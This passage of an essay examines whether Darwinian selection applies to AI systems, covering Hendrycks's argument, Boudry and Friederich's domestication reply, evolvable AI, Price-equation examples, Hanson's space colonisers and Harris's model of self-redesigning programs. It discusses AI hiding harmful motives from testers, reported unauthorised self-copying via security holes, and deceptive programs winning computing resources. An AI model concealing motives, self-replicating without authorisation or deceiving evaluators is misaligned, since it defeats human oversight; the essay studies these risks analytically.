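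They add the dimension they consider most important, how far intelligent agents direct the process. They also ask where Hendrycks expects mutations to come from, since he doesn't specify whether he means copying errors or designers' deliberate changes. The Hugging Face data provide a partial answer for present-day models. Developers make the changes, and often many developers make the same one.

| Dimension | Typical Darwinian population | Fine-tuned families |
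|---|---|---|
| Copying | Very accurate, with a few errors | Exact for files, with large changes when people fine-tune |
| Source of variation | Small random changes | Training that people choose |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Mostly from one parent, with some merging and learning from other models |
| Who reproduces | A separate line of reproductive cells | Mostly fine-tunes, seldom quantised versions |
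| Cause of success | The individual's own features | Unclear, with the publisher's fame a likely factor |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers and users |

Boudry and Friederich also point out that AI developers share improvements across lineages, which tangles their lines of descent. Companies borrow ideas from each other, and models can pick up traits from other models' output, as in subliminal learning. On Hugging Face, however, merges were considerably rarer than other derivatives, so the declared parentage of models there looks more like a tree than Boudry and Friederich suggest. The tangling would have to come from shared data and methods, which the parentage tags don't record.

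### AI development as domestication

Boudry and Friederich prefer a comparison with domestic animals. On the usual definition, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well as wolves do, since they vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring. But people have bred many kinds of dog to be obedient and gentle, and they often kill dogs that attack humans or stop them from breeding. Selection has made these dogs less aggressive because aggressive ones left fewer offspring.

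Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he uses the broad meaning, which includes selective breeding, to show that AI development qualifies. He then predicts selfishness, which follows mainly from the narrow meaning, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks writes in an appendix that the distinction has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it matters little to whether the conditions for natural selection are met, but they think it is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

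This is a strong reply to the general claim that selection favours selfishness. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that it doesn't show AI will be safe. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. A system counts as domesticated if people control which versions survive, however dangerous those versions are.

Market competition is a harder case, because many companies together may produce an outcome that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich respond with the example of aviation, where airlines compete on safety because passengers and regulators demand it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight in 1988 exposed security failures that helped to bankrupt the airline. They also cite nuclear energy, which became safer over the decades although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards. These examples show that competition can favour safety when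 customers, courts and regulators punish companies that neglect it. The examples are less reassuring about harms that customers can't see or that fall on someone else.

Boudry and Friederich accept two differences between AI and those technologies. AI has far more uses, which makes it harder for regulators to list the ways it can fail, and its inner workings are largely opaque. They argue that neither difference makes selection blind. People bred crops and animals long before anyone knew about DNA. Those breeders also made mistakes, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

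One objection is that a selfish AI could understand how people were selecting it and hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so selection hasn't explained where the selfishness came from. For the process to count as Darwinian, selfishness would have to grow over many generations without the designers noticing and acting against it. One round of testing does little to increase the share of models that hide harmful traits. If 8 of 100 candidate models are openly harmful and 2 hide their harmfulness, removing the 8 raises the hidden share only from 2% to 2.2%. That share could grow further if developers repeatedly bred from the survivors while new forms of concealment kept arising, or if the hidden type was better at its job and had many more descendants. Training can also produce harmful traits directly, without selection, which is a separate danger.

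Families on Hugging Face fit domestication in one respect, because people decide to make each new fine-tune, but no single breeder plans the whole. Boudry and Friederich mention what Darwin called "unconscious selection", which falls between planned breeding and natural selection. People keep and breed the animals they like best, and over time the breed changes although nobody set out to change it. Thousands of developers who each pick a convenient base model could change the population of models in the same way.

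### Breeders and ecosystems

The dispute resumed in April 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They defined it as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution (the blog The NESS, 2026, gives the same definition). According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute with researchers on the team, they expected that selection would probably favour greater cognitive ability and that this might erode human control.

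The three researchers distinguished breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry likens the first to domestication and the second to "going feral", when domestic animals escape and breed by themselves. He counts current AI development techniques as breeding. Developers repeatedly vary and select prompts or whole models, but people set the tests and decide what survives.

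Boudry made his case to general readers in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), published in Quillette. He accepted that evolution deserves more attention in debates about AI but thought the danger was further off than the three researchers suggested. In *What Does AI Want?*, he describes how he then condensed his arguments into a commentary for the journal.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that selective breeding by humans can go wrong too. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare, catastrophic failures. A simple calculation supports the point about tests. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, that would be about 300 failures a day.

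Breeders can also choose the wrong test. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which agents generate variants of themselves, score them and keep the best. When the scoring rewards the wrong behaviour, generating more variants only brings the agents to that behaviour faster, while their scores keep improving. The same could happen to a human breeder with a poor test, so control over reproduction doesn't guarantee a good result.

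Müller and colleagues also think breeding could lead to an ecosystem. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which systems exploited security holes to copy themselves without authorisation. They concede that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make the transition possible. Deception would help by giving an AI leverage over people.

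In much of their reply, they invoke the precautionary principle and argue that, when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This may be a good reason to regulate early, but it doesn't help estimate how close the danger is, which is what Boudry had disputed. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat.

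### Evidence that would decide between them

Some of the disagreement is about definitions, which no data will settle. The rest is about how much selection there is in AI development, which traits it favours and who does the selecting.

The first of these can be measured now, because Laufer and colleagues have published their data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of parents and 70% of their children were English-only models, a rise of 30 percentage points. If English-only parents had 1.2 times the average number of children, the selection term would be 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.4, or 8 points. The other 22 would be changes that developers made between parent and child. A result like this would favour Boudry and Friederich's picture of directed change. A large selection term that persisted among models from different years would favour Hendrycks. To control for publishers' fame, researchers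 could compare siblings from similar publishers and check whether the trait predicts which ones have children.

Such a test should measure the traits people worry about. Researchers could test fine-tuned models for deception or resistance to being switched off, then count each model's descendants. Hendrycks's argument implies that models with these traits will tend to leave more descendants as competition increases. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed the traits out, so models with them should leave fewer. A study of metadata such as licences can't test either prediction.

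Evidence about who selects AI systems would have to come from records of how those systems spread. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but argue that regulators can't act on it without measurable thresholds. They propose that existing AI risk reviews also assess evolvability, both of the model and of the whole system in which it operates. One useful measure would be the share of running copies that no person decided to make. If it stayed near zero, domestication would remain a better description than natural selection.

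A rising share would mean that AI systems were going feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but not necessarily that they were evolving. A model that escaped and copied its own file exactly would produce identical descendants. They would start to evolve only if something made the copies differ.

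## Does perfect copying end selection?

Suppose two different AI models escaped and each copied its own file exactly. Neither line would change, yet one could still crowd out the other. Exact copying prevents new differences, but selection can still act on existing ones.

When copying is exact, only the selection term of the Price equation remains:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

The covariance is zero when all individuals are alike, or when their differences do not affect how many copies they leave. Otherwise the mix of types keeps changing, however accurate the copying is.

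### Two designs that never change

Let design A make up 1% of a large population and design B the other 99%. Neither ever makes a copying error, and A leaves 1.01 copies for every copy that B leaves. The ratio of A to B starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 1% per generation. For A to reach 99% of the population, the ratio has to become 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times as large. That takes

ln(9801) / ln(1.01) ≈ 924

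generations.

| Generation | Share of design A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 200 | 7% |
| 462 | 50% |
| 700 | 91% |
| 924 | 99% |

A's share of the population changes slowly when either design is rare, because the covariance depends on how mixed the population is. The covariance is about 0.0001 when A is at 1%, rises to 0.0025 when the two designs are equally common, and falls back to about 0.0001 when A is at 99%.

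Copying errors could have cancelled this advantage, as they did for the ten parents. If one copy in a hundred were faulty, each A would leave only 0.9999 intact copies for every copy of B, so A succeeds in this example because its copying is perfect.

Perfect copying gives some protection against types that begin as a single individual. By the 2s rule, a lone A in a population of constant size has only about a 2% chance of founding a lasting line. In living things the same mutation may arise again, but among exact copiers a design that dies out is gone unless somebody rebuilds it. A design that starts with thousands of individuals is practically certain to survive this early risk of dying out by chance.

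### Twenty bits

Selection of this kind adds little information. Raising a type from one in a million to the whole population supplies log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. Starting from 1%, as design A did, it supplies fewer than seven. A bigger advantage speeds up the process but doesn't change the total. A type that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals goes from one in a million to half the population in about 20 generations, while one with a 1% advantage takes about 1,390. Yudkowsky thought that complex features need hundreds of bits.

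Selection without copying errors also stops at the best type present at the start, as in Fisher's case. If a million designs had normally distributed copying speeds with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, the fastest would be at about 124. Selection could raise the average to about 124 and would then stop, whereas mutation could eventually produce a design at 130.

The LessWrong wiki's summary of the 2007 post, reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, includes "continuing sources of new variation" among the requirements for large cumulative effects. Yudkowsky only implies this requirement in his own list, which includes variation that lasts through many iterations. Exact copying removes the source of new variation, so his conclusion about complex adaptations holds even for a population that starts out varied.

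But the number of bits measures only how narrow a choice is, and a choice of few bits can have large consequences. If people had designed a million complete minds, each with different goals, 20 bits would be enough to pick out any one of them. The designers would already have supplied the complexity, and selection would decide only which mind's goals prevailed.

### Where uniformity comes from

Yudkowsky assumes in his argument about nanodevices that they all share one design, as do Freitas and Merkle in their advice. This is reasonable if a single manufacturer releases a single design. But if two manufacturers released different designs, both with encrypted instructions, the encryption would preserve the difference between them as faithfully as it preserved everything else. Selection would then act on that difference for as long as the devices kept replacing one another.

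A population can be uniform because all its members descend from one original, or because one type has already displaced the rest. In the second case, selection has already happened, so the uniformity is no reason to think selection won't occur. AI models are not uniform today, as Hugging Face records show. The argument that exact copying prevents selection therefore needs a further premise to apply to minds, either that they will all come from a single source or that one type will displace the rest and its traits will be no cause for concern.

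### Colonists who start out rare

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, wrote the comment about the broken off-switch under *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. His second example was the space colonisers that Hanson had described nine years earlier. Bostrom wrote that they might gain little complexity, but that selection could still ensure that a type "present but very rare at time=0" came to dominate the frontier.

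The colonisers come from Hanson's model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which "seeds" travel between "oases", such as stars. A colony grows at an oasis and then spends its resources launching new seeds, many of which perish on the way. The first seed to land on an empty oasis keeps it, since Hanson thought property rights would be especially hard to enforce against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. How fast a line of colonists advances depends on the length of each hop and the time between successive landings, which includes the time spent growing.

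To illustrate selection with invented numbers, suppose each hop covers 10 light years and takes 100 years. A colony can launch eight seeds after growing for 100 years, or proportionally fewer if the colonists leave earlier, and one seed in four survives. Patient colonists wait the full 100 years, so each colony founds two more on average and the line advances 10 light years every 200 years. Hasty colonists leave after 60 years, so each colony founds only 1.2 more on average, but the line advances 10 light years every 160 years.

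After 8,000 years the hasty colonists are 500 light years from home and the patient ones 400. By then each original hasty colony has about 9,000 descendants at the front (1.2 to the 50th power). From then on, patient colonists increasingly arrive at stars that are already occupied. Patient colonies produce more offspring each, but they lose because they reproduce too late.

Even the hasty colonists could be outrun by a type that waited 55 years, which would be slightly faster and would still grow in number. Hanson showed that this ends only when each colony's seeds found, on average, one new colony, because any higher average would leave room for a faster type. In the example, the limit is a wait of 50 years. Colonists at the limit turn almost everything they gather into seeds that die in flight, which is the waste that Hanson's title refers to. They would also give up a huge number of ordinary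 seeds for tougher ones. If the risk per light year is constant, colonists whose seeds face half the risk need only the square root of the number, so a million such seeds do as well as a trillion ordinary ones.

This selection can happen without copying errors, because Hanson assumed only "sufficient diversity or mutability of colonist values". Exact copying removes mutability but preserves any diversity among the first colonists. With mutation, the frontier ends up with the fastest strategy that technology allows, whereas exact copying limits it to the fastest strategy among the first colonists. If the shortest initial wait was 60 years, 60 years remains the winning strategy.

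Hanson's equations describe colonists after selection has finished, when they share the same preferences and technology. They don't show how long the fast type takes to win. He cites simulations by William Bainbridge in which selection appeared over fairly small distances, but the claim rests mainly on the logic of first arrival. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson applies the same logic to colonists who "choose not to replicate" and expects others to outnumber them.

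It is less clear how much of space such colonists would affect. In March 1998 the computer scientist Wei Dai asked Hanson whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders. If competing regions concentrated their resources there, the wave might leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see. In the finished paper he notes that most of the colonised volume will eventually lie far behind the frontier. He expects few colonists to remain there, and those few to be hurrying to catch up. The interior would then reflect the frontier colonists' values mainly through what they had used up as they passed.

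### Bostrom's fitness maximisers

Bostrom had written about these dangers at greater length in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He compared agents who value things like leisure, art and conversation for their own sake with agents who care only about increasing their numbers. Leisure, art and conversation use resources, so unless they also help an agent compete, for instance by attracting partners, agents who do without them will gradually take over.

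He imagined two ways this could end. In one, minds running as software find it efficient to replace their own faculties with standard modules, until the economy is full of complex activity but no one in it is conscious. In the other, conscious beings survive but do only repetitive work, because nothing else pays.

Minds that copy themselves exactly don't drift into replacing their faculties, although they might still do it on purpose. Exact copying doesn't prevent the future of endless work, because no one has to change for it to happen. It is enough that some agents who care only about multiplying exist at the beginning and that nothing stops them.

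How quickly they would win depends on what share of their gains the other agents spend on pleasures. Suppose that an agent that reinvests everything doubles its numbers each year, while one that spends a tenth of its gains on pleasures grows by a factor of 1.9. The first kind gains about 5% a year on the second. Starting from 1% of the population, it would make up half in about 90 years. If the second kind spent only a thousandth of its gains on pleasures, this would take more than 9,000 years. Pleasures that use few resources might therefore survive for a very long time.

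### When copies act as one

Exact copying may also change what selection acts on. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers emulations, programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do their work and that anyone with the hardware could copy cheaply. Shulman, then a visiting fellow at an institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, argued that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a January 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent programs in general and compared such groups to social insects.

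Suppose ten minds would each leave ten copies. If one of them stops copying and guards the rest, the other nine can leave 12 each, so the group leaves 108 copies instead of 100. If the guard's design differs from the others', that design disappears, however useful the guard was. If all ten are copies of one mind, the same design leaves all 108, and a copy can take on whichever role the group needs. Groups with guards then leave 8% more copies than groups without, and would go from 1% to 99% of all groups in about 120 generations.

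Members of a group of exact copies don't differ in anything they pass on, so there is no selection within the group. If several such groups have different designs, the Price equation's covariance between a group's design and its growth remains, and selection continues between groups until only one is left.

Copies stop being identical once they have different experiences, so the groups might break up. Shulman answers that a group can save a version it has tested thoroughly, copy it for each task, and delete the copies before their values drift, perhaps with the copies' consent. Each new copy comes from the saved version rather than from a working copy, so changes don't accumulate, just as people who download a model from its publisher don't pick up errors from each other's copies.

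Identical motives don't guarantee cooperation, though. If each copy wants its own survival, two copies may fight over the last computer. Shulman's argument requires only that some minds cooperate with their copies, since their groups would outcompete the rest. This again requires variety at the start, though much less than a complex adaptation would.

Shulman thought the abilities and internal coordination of such groups could increase the danger that they override human values, but could also help solve problems that require worldwide coordination. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog, Hanson treated Shulman's paper as a supporting argument for a view he attributed to Yudkowsky's institute, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

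### Could one power prevent competition?

Bostrom, too, proposed a single ruling power, which he called a singleton, as the remedy in 2004. He argued that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could keep evolution from eliminating what people value, and that such a policy would require a singleton, which could be a world government or a machine.

A singleton could make the covariance zero without making everyone alike, by allotting every design the same number of copies per individual. Design A would then stay at 1% for as long as the allotment lasted, even though it could copy itself faster without the limit.

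Hanson had told Bradbury in 2003 that nothing less would work. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In familiar biology, coordination is only local, among the genes in a body or the creatures in a tribe, which is why biologists can predict behaviour from selection.

If colonists 2,000 light years away broke the rules, a ruler on Earth would learn of it 2,000 years later, and any response would take at least as long to arrive. By then the offenders would have moved on. So the ruler would need agents on every ship from the beginning, and they would have to remain loyal for thousands of generations without supervision. Exact copying would make this much easier, since the ruler could send copies of itself or of some mind it had tested. Exact copying does not prevent rivals from competing,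 but it could keep a single winner from splitting into new rivals.

The copying-fidelity argument is a good reply to the claim that selection must continue forever, but it doesn't show that the outcome will be good. If several powers compete and one wins, that contest is a round of one-step selection, and the winner's goals stay fixed for as long as it copies itself exactly.

### Does it help if there are few rivals?

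There may never be more than a handful of competing minds, because the first few very capable ones might prevent others from appearing.

Having few rivals doesn't by itself weaken selection. In the example of the two designs, one took over completely. The selection term depends on how evenly the types share the population and how much their growth rates differ, so two equally common types leave more room for change than one common type with a thousand rare ones. Having few rivals does limit the choice, since selection can supply at most one bit between two equally common designs, compared with 3.3 bits among ten.

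The chance that a dangerous type is present also falls when there are fewer independent designs. Suppose that one design in a thousand is a fitness maximiser in Bostrom's sense. The chance of at least one maximiser is about 0.5% among five independent designs and above 99% among 5,000. Exact copies don't raise this chance, because a million copies of one design are either all maximisers or all not.

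This reply is therefore strongest if dangerous types are rare accidents. It is much weaker if the traits that make a mind powerful also make it inclined to spread, because then even a small group of rivals could all be dangerous. Its strength also depends on whether the rivals can agree, which is usually easier for five parties than for 5,000.

### Births in a full world and in an empty one

Yudkowsky expected little selection among nanodevices because almost none would be built once they had run out of matter.

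Growth before that point would not last long enough for a design with a small advantage to take over. A population of bacterium-sized devices could double only about 227 times before using up all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. With an advantage of 1% per doubling, design A would go from 1% to about 9% of the population. The growth rates in the example of Bostrom's agents lead to the same problem. In the 90 years that the maximisers need to reach half the population, even their slower rivals would have multiplied by a factor of 10^25, so one tonne of them would have become more than a thousand times heavier than the Earth. The takeover could finish only if agents kept replacing one another after growth had stopped.

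Expansion through space is different, because colonists can't reach all the resources at once. In Hanson's model, deaths between oases offset the growth at each oasis, so births at the frontier don't cause a population explosion. The generations can continue as long as there are empty stars ahead.

The Milky Way is roughly a disc with a radius of 50,000 light years. Colonists who started from its centre and moved in hops of 10 light years would need 5,000 generations to reach the edge. Yudkowsky counted generations by the fraction of the whole population that is new, and by that count all the hops together would amount to only about 17 generations. The last hop, for example, would add only 0.04% to the number of settled stars. Design A's share would hardly change in 17 generations.

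But his conditions apply to the breeding population. If colonies in the interior have no empty stars within reach, only frontier colonies breed, and nearly all of those are new in each generation. Suppose A has a 1% advantage in founding new frontier colonies and colonists of both designs mix thoroughly there. A would make up half the frontier after 462 hops, when less than 1% of the disc had been settled, and 99% after 924 hops, when about 3% had been settled. Real colonists would mostly settle near their parents, so A would have to spread sideways along the frontier and would take longer. Even so, expansion into empty space could provide the births that are missing in a full world.

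The number of generations depends on the length of the hops. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops, which leave room for evolutionary pressure, with long-range colonisation, which has few generations. *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an extreme version of long-range colonisation by Armstrong and Sandberg. They argued that one solar system has enough matter and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would then copy itself and send probes to every star in its galaxy.

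That is about two rounds of reproduction instead of thousands. In two rounds, a 1% advantage would take design A from 1% to 1.02% of the colonists. Only very large differences would matter. A design that sent out a thousand times as many probes as its rivals would go from 1% to 91% in a single round. Such a difference is quite possible between a mind that wants to fill the universe and one that prefers to stay where it is, and the first mind could win without any copying errors.

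## Does deliberate redesign replace selection?

A mind that copies itself exactly can still change by writing a better version of itself and copying that instead. Yudkowsky thought that selection would add very little wherever minds design their own successors, because intelligence improves designs so much faster than selection does.

### A thousand bits in one step

The premise rests on counting bits, as Yudkowsky did for corporations. If only the better half of each generation reproduces, selection supplies one bit per generation. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from November 2007, gives that rate as the limit for a mammalian gene pool. At that rate, a change that takes a thousand bits to specify needs at least a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years for humans. A mind that understood its own design could write the whole change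 at once and test it before making any copies.

The physicist David MacKay calculated that a sexually reproducing population can exceed the one-bit limit, because mixing genes brings separate improvements together in one individual. The population's rate of information gain is roughly proportional to the square root of its genome size, which could mean about a thousand bits per generation for a genome of a million bits. But MacKay assumed that the effects of genes add up, which is rarely true of complicated machinery. Freitas and Merkle recommend that nanodevices never exchange instructions, which would rule out this speedup.

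Picking the best of many candidates is slow by the same measure. Choosing the best of a thousand random variants supplies about ten bits of selection. A developer who worked only this way would need a hundred rounds to supply a thousand bits, and would have to keep every earlier gain. An engineer who understands the problem never considers most of the bad candidates.

Some of an engineer's understanding comes from failed prototypes and discarded ideas, which is also a kind of selection. But it can be much faster than natural selection, because a mind can discard an idea in a fraction of a second, while natural selection depends on organisms being born and dying.

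### Would a superintelligence keep its goals?

In online discussions, some people have built this premise into a fuller case against evolution among superintelligences. They start by arguing that if 0.001% more storage is enough to prevent every mutation, a mind has no reason to accept mutations that would harm it more than using the extra storage would.

Their figure is generous. In a file of a trillion bits, a standard error-correcting code needs about 40 extra bits for each error it has to repair. At DNA's error rate, the model with 70 billion weights would pick up about 11,200 errors per copy, and 60 kilobytes of extra data would be enough to repair them. That is less than a millionth of the file. (Engineers normally use more, because one code for such a large file takes a lot of calculation.)

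The next step in the argument is that mutations would produce no improvement a superintelligence would miss. It would have designed and thoroughly optimised its own hardware, so almost any random change would make it worse, and it could find the rare improvements sooner by looking for them.

Finally, these writers expect a superintelligence to keep its goals, because it would judge any proposed change by its current goals, and a successor with different goals would do less to achieve them. It would accept a small change in its goals only in return for a large gain in intelligence. They therefore expect few risky rounds of self-improvement, perhaps none, and expect any that occur to end before the mind spreads to other stars.

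One objection is that error-correcting codes stop a mind from changing itself by accident but don't keep its goals stable when its reasoning changes, because the mind has to interpret those goals. Suppose an upgrade preserves every bit of the instruction "protect people." The old version took "people" to mean human beings. The new version thinks harder about what a person is, decides that the word also covers emulations of human brains, and behaves differently as a result.

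The reply was that this is the mind's version of the problem people face when they try to build AI that shares their goals, and is nothing like random mutation. That is right, but it means the risk depends on the number of redesigns rather than the number of copies. If each redesign has a 99% chance of preserving the goals, they have about a 90% chance of surviving ten redesigns and a 37% chance of surviving a hundred, however many exact copies the mind makes in between. A mind could limit the risk by stopping early, but it might then fall behind rivals that keep redesigning themselves.

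*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) gives a different reason to doubt that goals will last. Its example is a program that solves a sliding-tile puzzle by searching through possible moves and gives the highest score to the solution with the fewest steps. If the program can also rewrite its scoring rule so that every position scores infinity, no sequence of ordinary moves can beat that, so it rewrites the rule and stops working on the puzzle. The paper concludes that any superintelligence with a designed goal will eventually get around its safeguards, change its goal in the same way and become inert. It argues that only minds subject to evolution would keep going, because those that stopped would not persist.

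The conclusion depends on which rule the program uses to judge the rewrite. The rewrite looks perfect under the new rule, but a program using its present rule would reject it because the puzzle is still unsolved. Designers could build minds of either sort. If they built both, those that accepted such rewrites would become inert and stop multiplying while the others spread. This single step of selection would leave a population of minds that keep their goals.

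### New designs give selection something to work on

Among exact copiers, the transmission term of the Price equation is zero. Redesign makes this term large because successors differ from their parents. Redesign also restores the variation that exact copying does not replace.

Suppose four identical AI systems each leave two copies per generation. Each then redesigns itself, and the new versions leave 4, 3, 2 and 1 copies. Redesign alone raises the average from 2 to 2.5. In the next generation, the versions that leave more copies make up more of the population, which raises the average to 3. Selection had nothing to act on while the systems were identical, but after the redesign it raised the average by as much as the redesign had.

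If all four systems had found the version that leaves four copies, the average would have doubled and selection would again have had no differences to act on. Redesign can therefore replace selection only if the designers converge on the same design as well as work quickly. Convergence is plausible for engineering problems with one best answer but much less plausible for goals, since each mind would design its successor to serve the goals it already has. If a dozen minds each made a different thousand-bit change, competition would need to supply fewer than four bits to choose among the results.

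Metzger wrote in 2004 that competition would temper what intelligence designed, and Hanson had earlier made a similar point about creatures that direct their own evolution. Faster redesign doesn't rebut either point, because it can also produce differences faster.

Some writers extend the argument to a single mind. A large AI consists of many parts, including programs, chips and the factories that make them, and variants of these parts that were copied more often could spread inside it. The AI has a good defence, since it can compare each part with a reference copy and replace any that differ. This works well for software but less well for anything the parts learn while they operate, because the reference copy doesn't contain it.

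### A tree of self-designed programs

The examples so far cover one or two generations. Harris developed a mathematical theory of what happens when AI systems repeatedly design their successors. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but he expects a redesigned AI to have little in common with its parent. The number of possible programs that fit into one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a line of redesigns would practically never return to an earlier program.

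He therefore represents the possibilities as an endlessly branching tree. Each program has a fixed probability of producing each of its possible successors. People can't control these probabilities because they follow from how the program works, but they do control fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing resources they give to a program's descendants. A program's share of the population grows if its descendants receive more resources than average.

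In this model, fitness doesn't have to rise. In the simplest case, the tree has no branches, so each program has only one possible successor. If every successor is worse than its parent, fitness falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent it because there are no alternatives to choose between. A program that does useful work may also be a poor designer, and a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards something better.

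What matters in the long run is a quantity Harris calls the lineage exponent, the growth factor per generation that a program's whole line of descent settles down to. If F₁ is the program's own fitness, F₂ the average fitness of its immediate successors, and so on, the lineage exponent is the value that

(F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₛ)^(1/s)

approaches as the number of generations, s, increases. Take a program A with a fitness of 3, whose descendants all have a fitness of 1.1, and a program B with a fitness of 1, whose descendants all have a fitness of 2.

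| Generations | Size of A's line | Size of B's line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 16 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 512 |
| 20 | 18 | 524,288 |

The lineage exponent is 1.1 for A and 2 for B, so B's line takes over even though A starts with three times B's fitness. Over many generations, selection therefore favours programs that are good at designing good designers, even if other programs do better at first.

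A descendant's lineage exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes everything the descendant produces. In one of Harris's examples, the starting program has a fitness of 1 and each program is equally likely to produce a better or a worse successor. The change in fitness is 1/2 at the first step and halves at each later step. A line that improves every time approaches a fitness of 2. A line whose first step is bad falls to 0.5 and can never get above 1, even if every later redesign is an improvement. Every line with even one bad step eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

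### Locked copies

Harris then looks for a condition that makes fitness rise reliably. A modest candidate is that every program has at least a minimum chance, η, of producing a successor as fit as itself. This sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness can still rise and fall forever.

The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the average fitness converges to the highest value that any line can reach, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to that value.

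For example, suppose the highest possible fitness is 2 and η is 5%. An unlocked program with a fitness of 2 leaves at most 1.9 unlocked successors, because at least 5% of its successors are locked. A locked program with the same fitness leaves 2 locked copies. So even if every redesign is as good as possible, the ratio of locked copies to unlocked programs grows by at least 5% per generation, or about 170-fold in a hundred generations.

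Yudkowsky expected exact copying to leave selection with no differences to act on. In Harris's model, redesign keeps supplying differences, and exact copying preserves the best results so that later mistakes can't destroy them. The population ends up almost entirely made up of exact copiers, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, but only after selection has determined which programs they copy.

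Change needn't stop even then. If successive designs had fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, there would be no best design, and locked copies of newer designs would keep displacing older ones as the average approached 1. If fitness has no upper limit, the result fails, because a new program may be so successful that its line outnumbers everything before it, even though most of its successors are useless. This can happen repeatedly.

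The condition is also hard to meet. Developers can easily store an exact copy of every model, but a stored file has no descendants. Locking requires people to give old designs computing resources in every generation, in proportion to their fitness, while newer designs compete for the same machines.

### When deception earns computing power

People may give an AI more resources because it is useful or because it has persuaded them that it is. Harris models this by making fitness the sum of a contribution from genuine capability and one from deception. He assumes the two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than others at designing capable successors. With locking and limited fitness, both contributions converge to their maximum values.

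Suppose capability can add at most 1.5 to a program's fitness and deception at most 0.5. A fully capable, honest program then has a fitness of 1.5, and an equally capable, fully deceptive one has 2. The deceptive line grows by a third relative to the honest line in each generation, so it goes from a millionth of the honest line's size to the same size in about 48 generations. A smaller reward for deception would delay this but not prevent it. If deception added at most 0.01, it would take about 2,100 generations.

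This depends on deception increasing fitness overall. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and cut off their resources, selection would work against deception. But Harris's model leaves out any reaction by people or AI systems to each other's behaviour, so its evaluators never learn.

He suggests basing reproduction on automatic, objective tests instead of human judgement. He accepts that programs could still exploit the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour programs that fool people. He also warns that a rising average doesn't guarantee safety. If only one program in a billion is unfit, a population of a trillion still contains a thousand unfit programs, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

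The model also excludes communication, coalitions and strategic competition between lines. Because it treats programs as points on a tree, it cannot represent merging two systems or reusing part of an old one, although developers do both. It tracks proportions and ignores chance, so a promising line cannot die out through early bad luck.

### How much faster is directed adaptation?

Unlike Harris, Lo and Zhao compare the speed of redesign with that of selection, using a model in which a population has to adapt to a sudden change in its environment.

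In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and each individual chooses one of two actions. Only the action that fits the state produces offspring. If the first state occurs 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose the first action. A lineage that always chose the first action would die out as soon as the second state occurred.

In Lo and Zhao's main example, the chance of the first state jumps from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still choose the first action 40% of the time. Lo and Zhao measure this mistake by how much growth the population loses compared with the best behaviour, and they consider three ways to reduce that loss.

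- Under Darwinian evolution, nobody changes, and the rare well-adapted type has to outgrow the rest.
- Under Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn, and pass on a behaviour that closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in each generation (10% in the example).
- Under agent-directed evolution, they first generate variants of themselves, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before.

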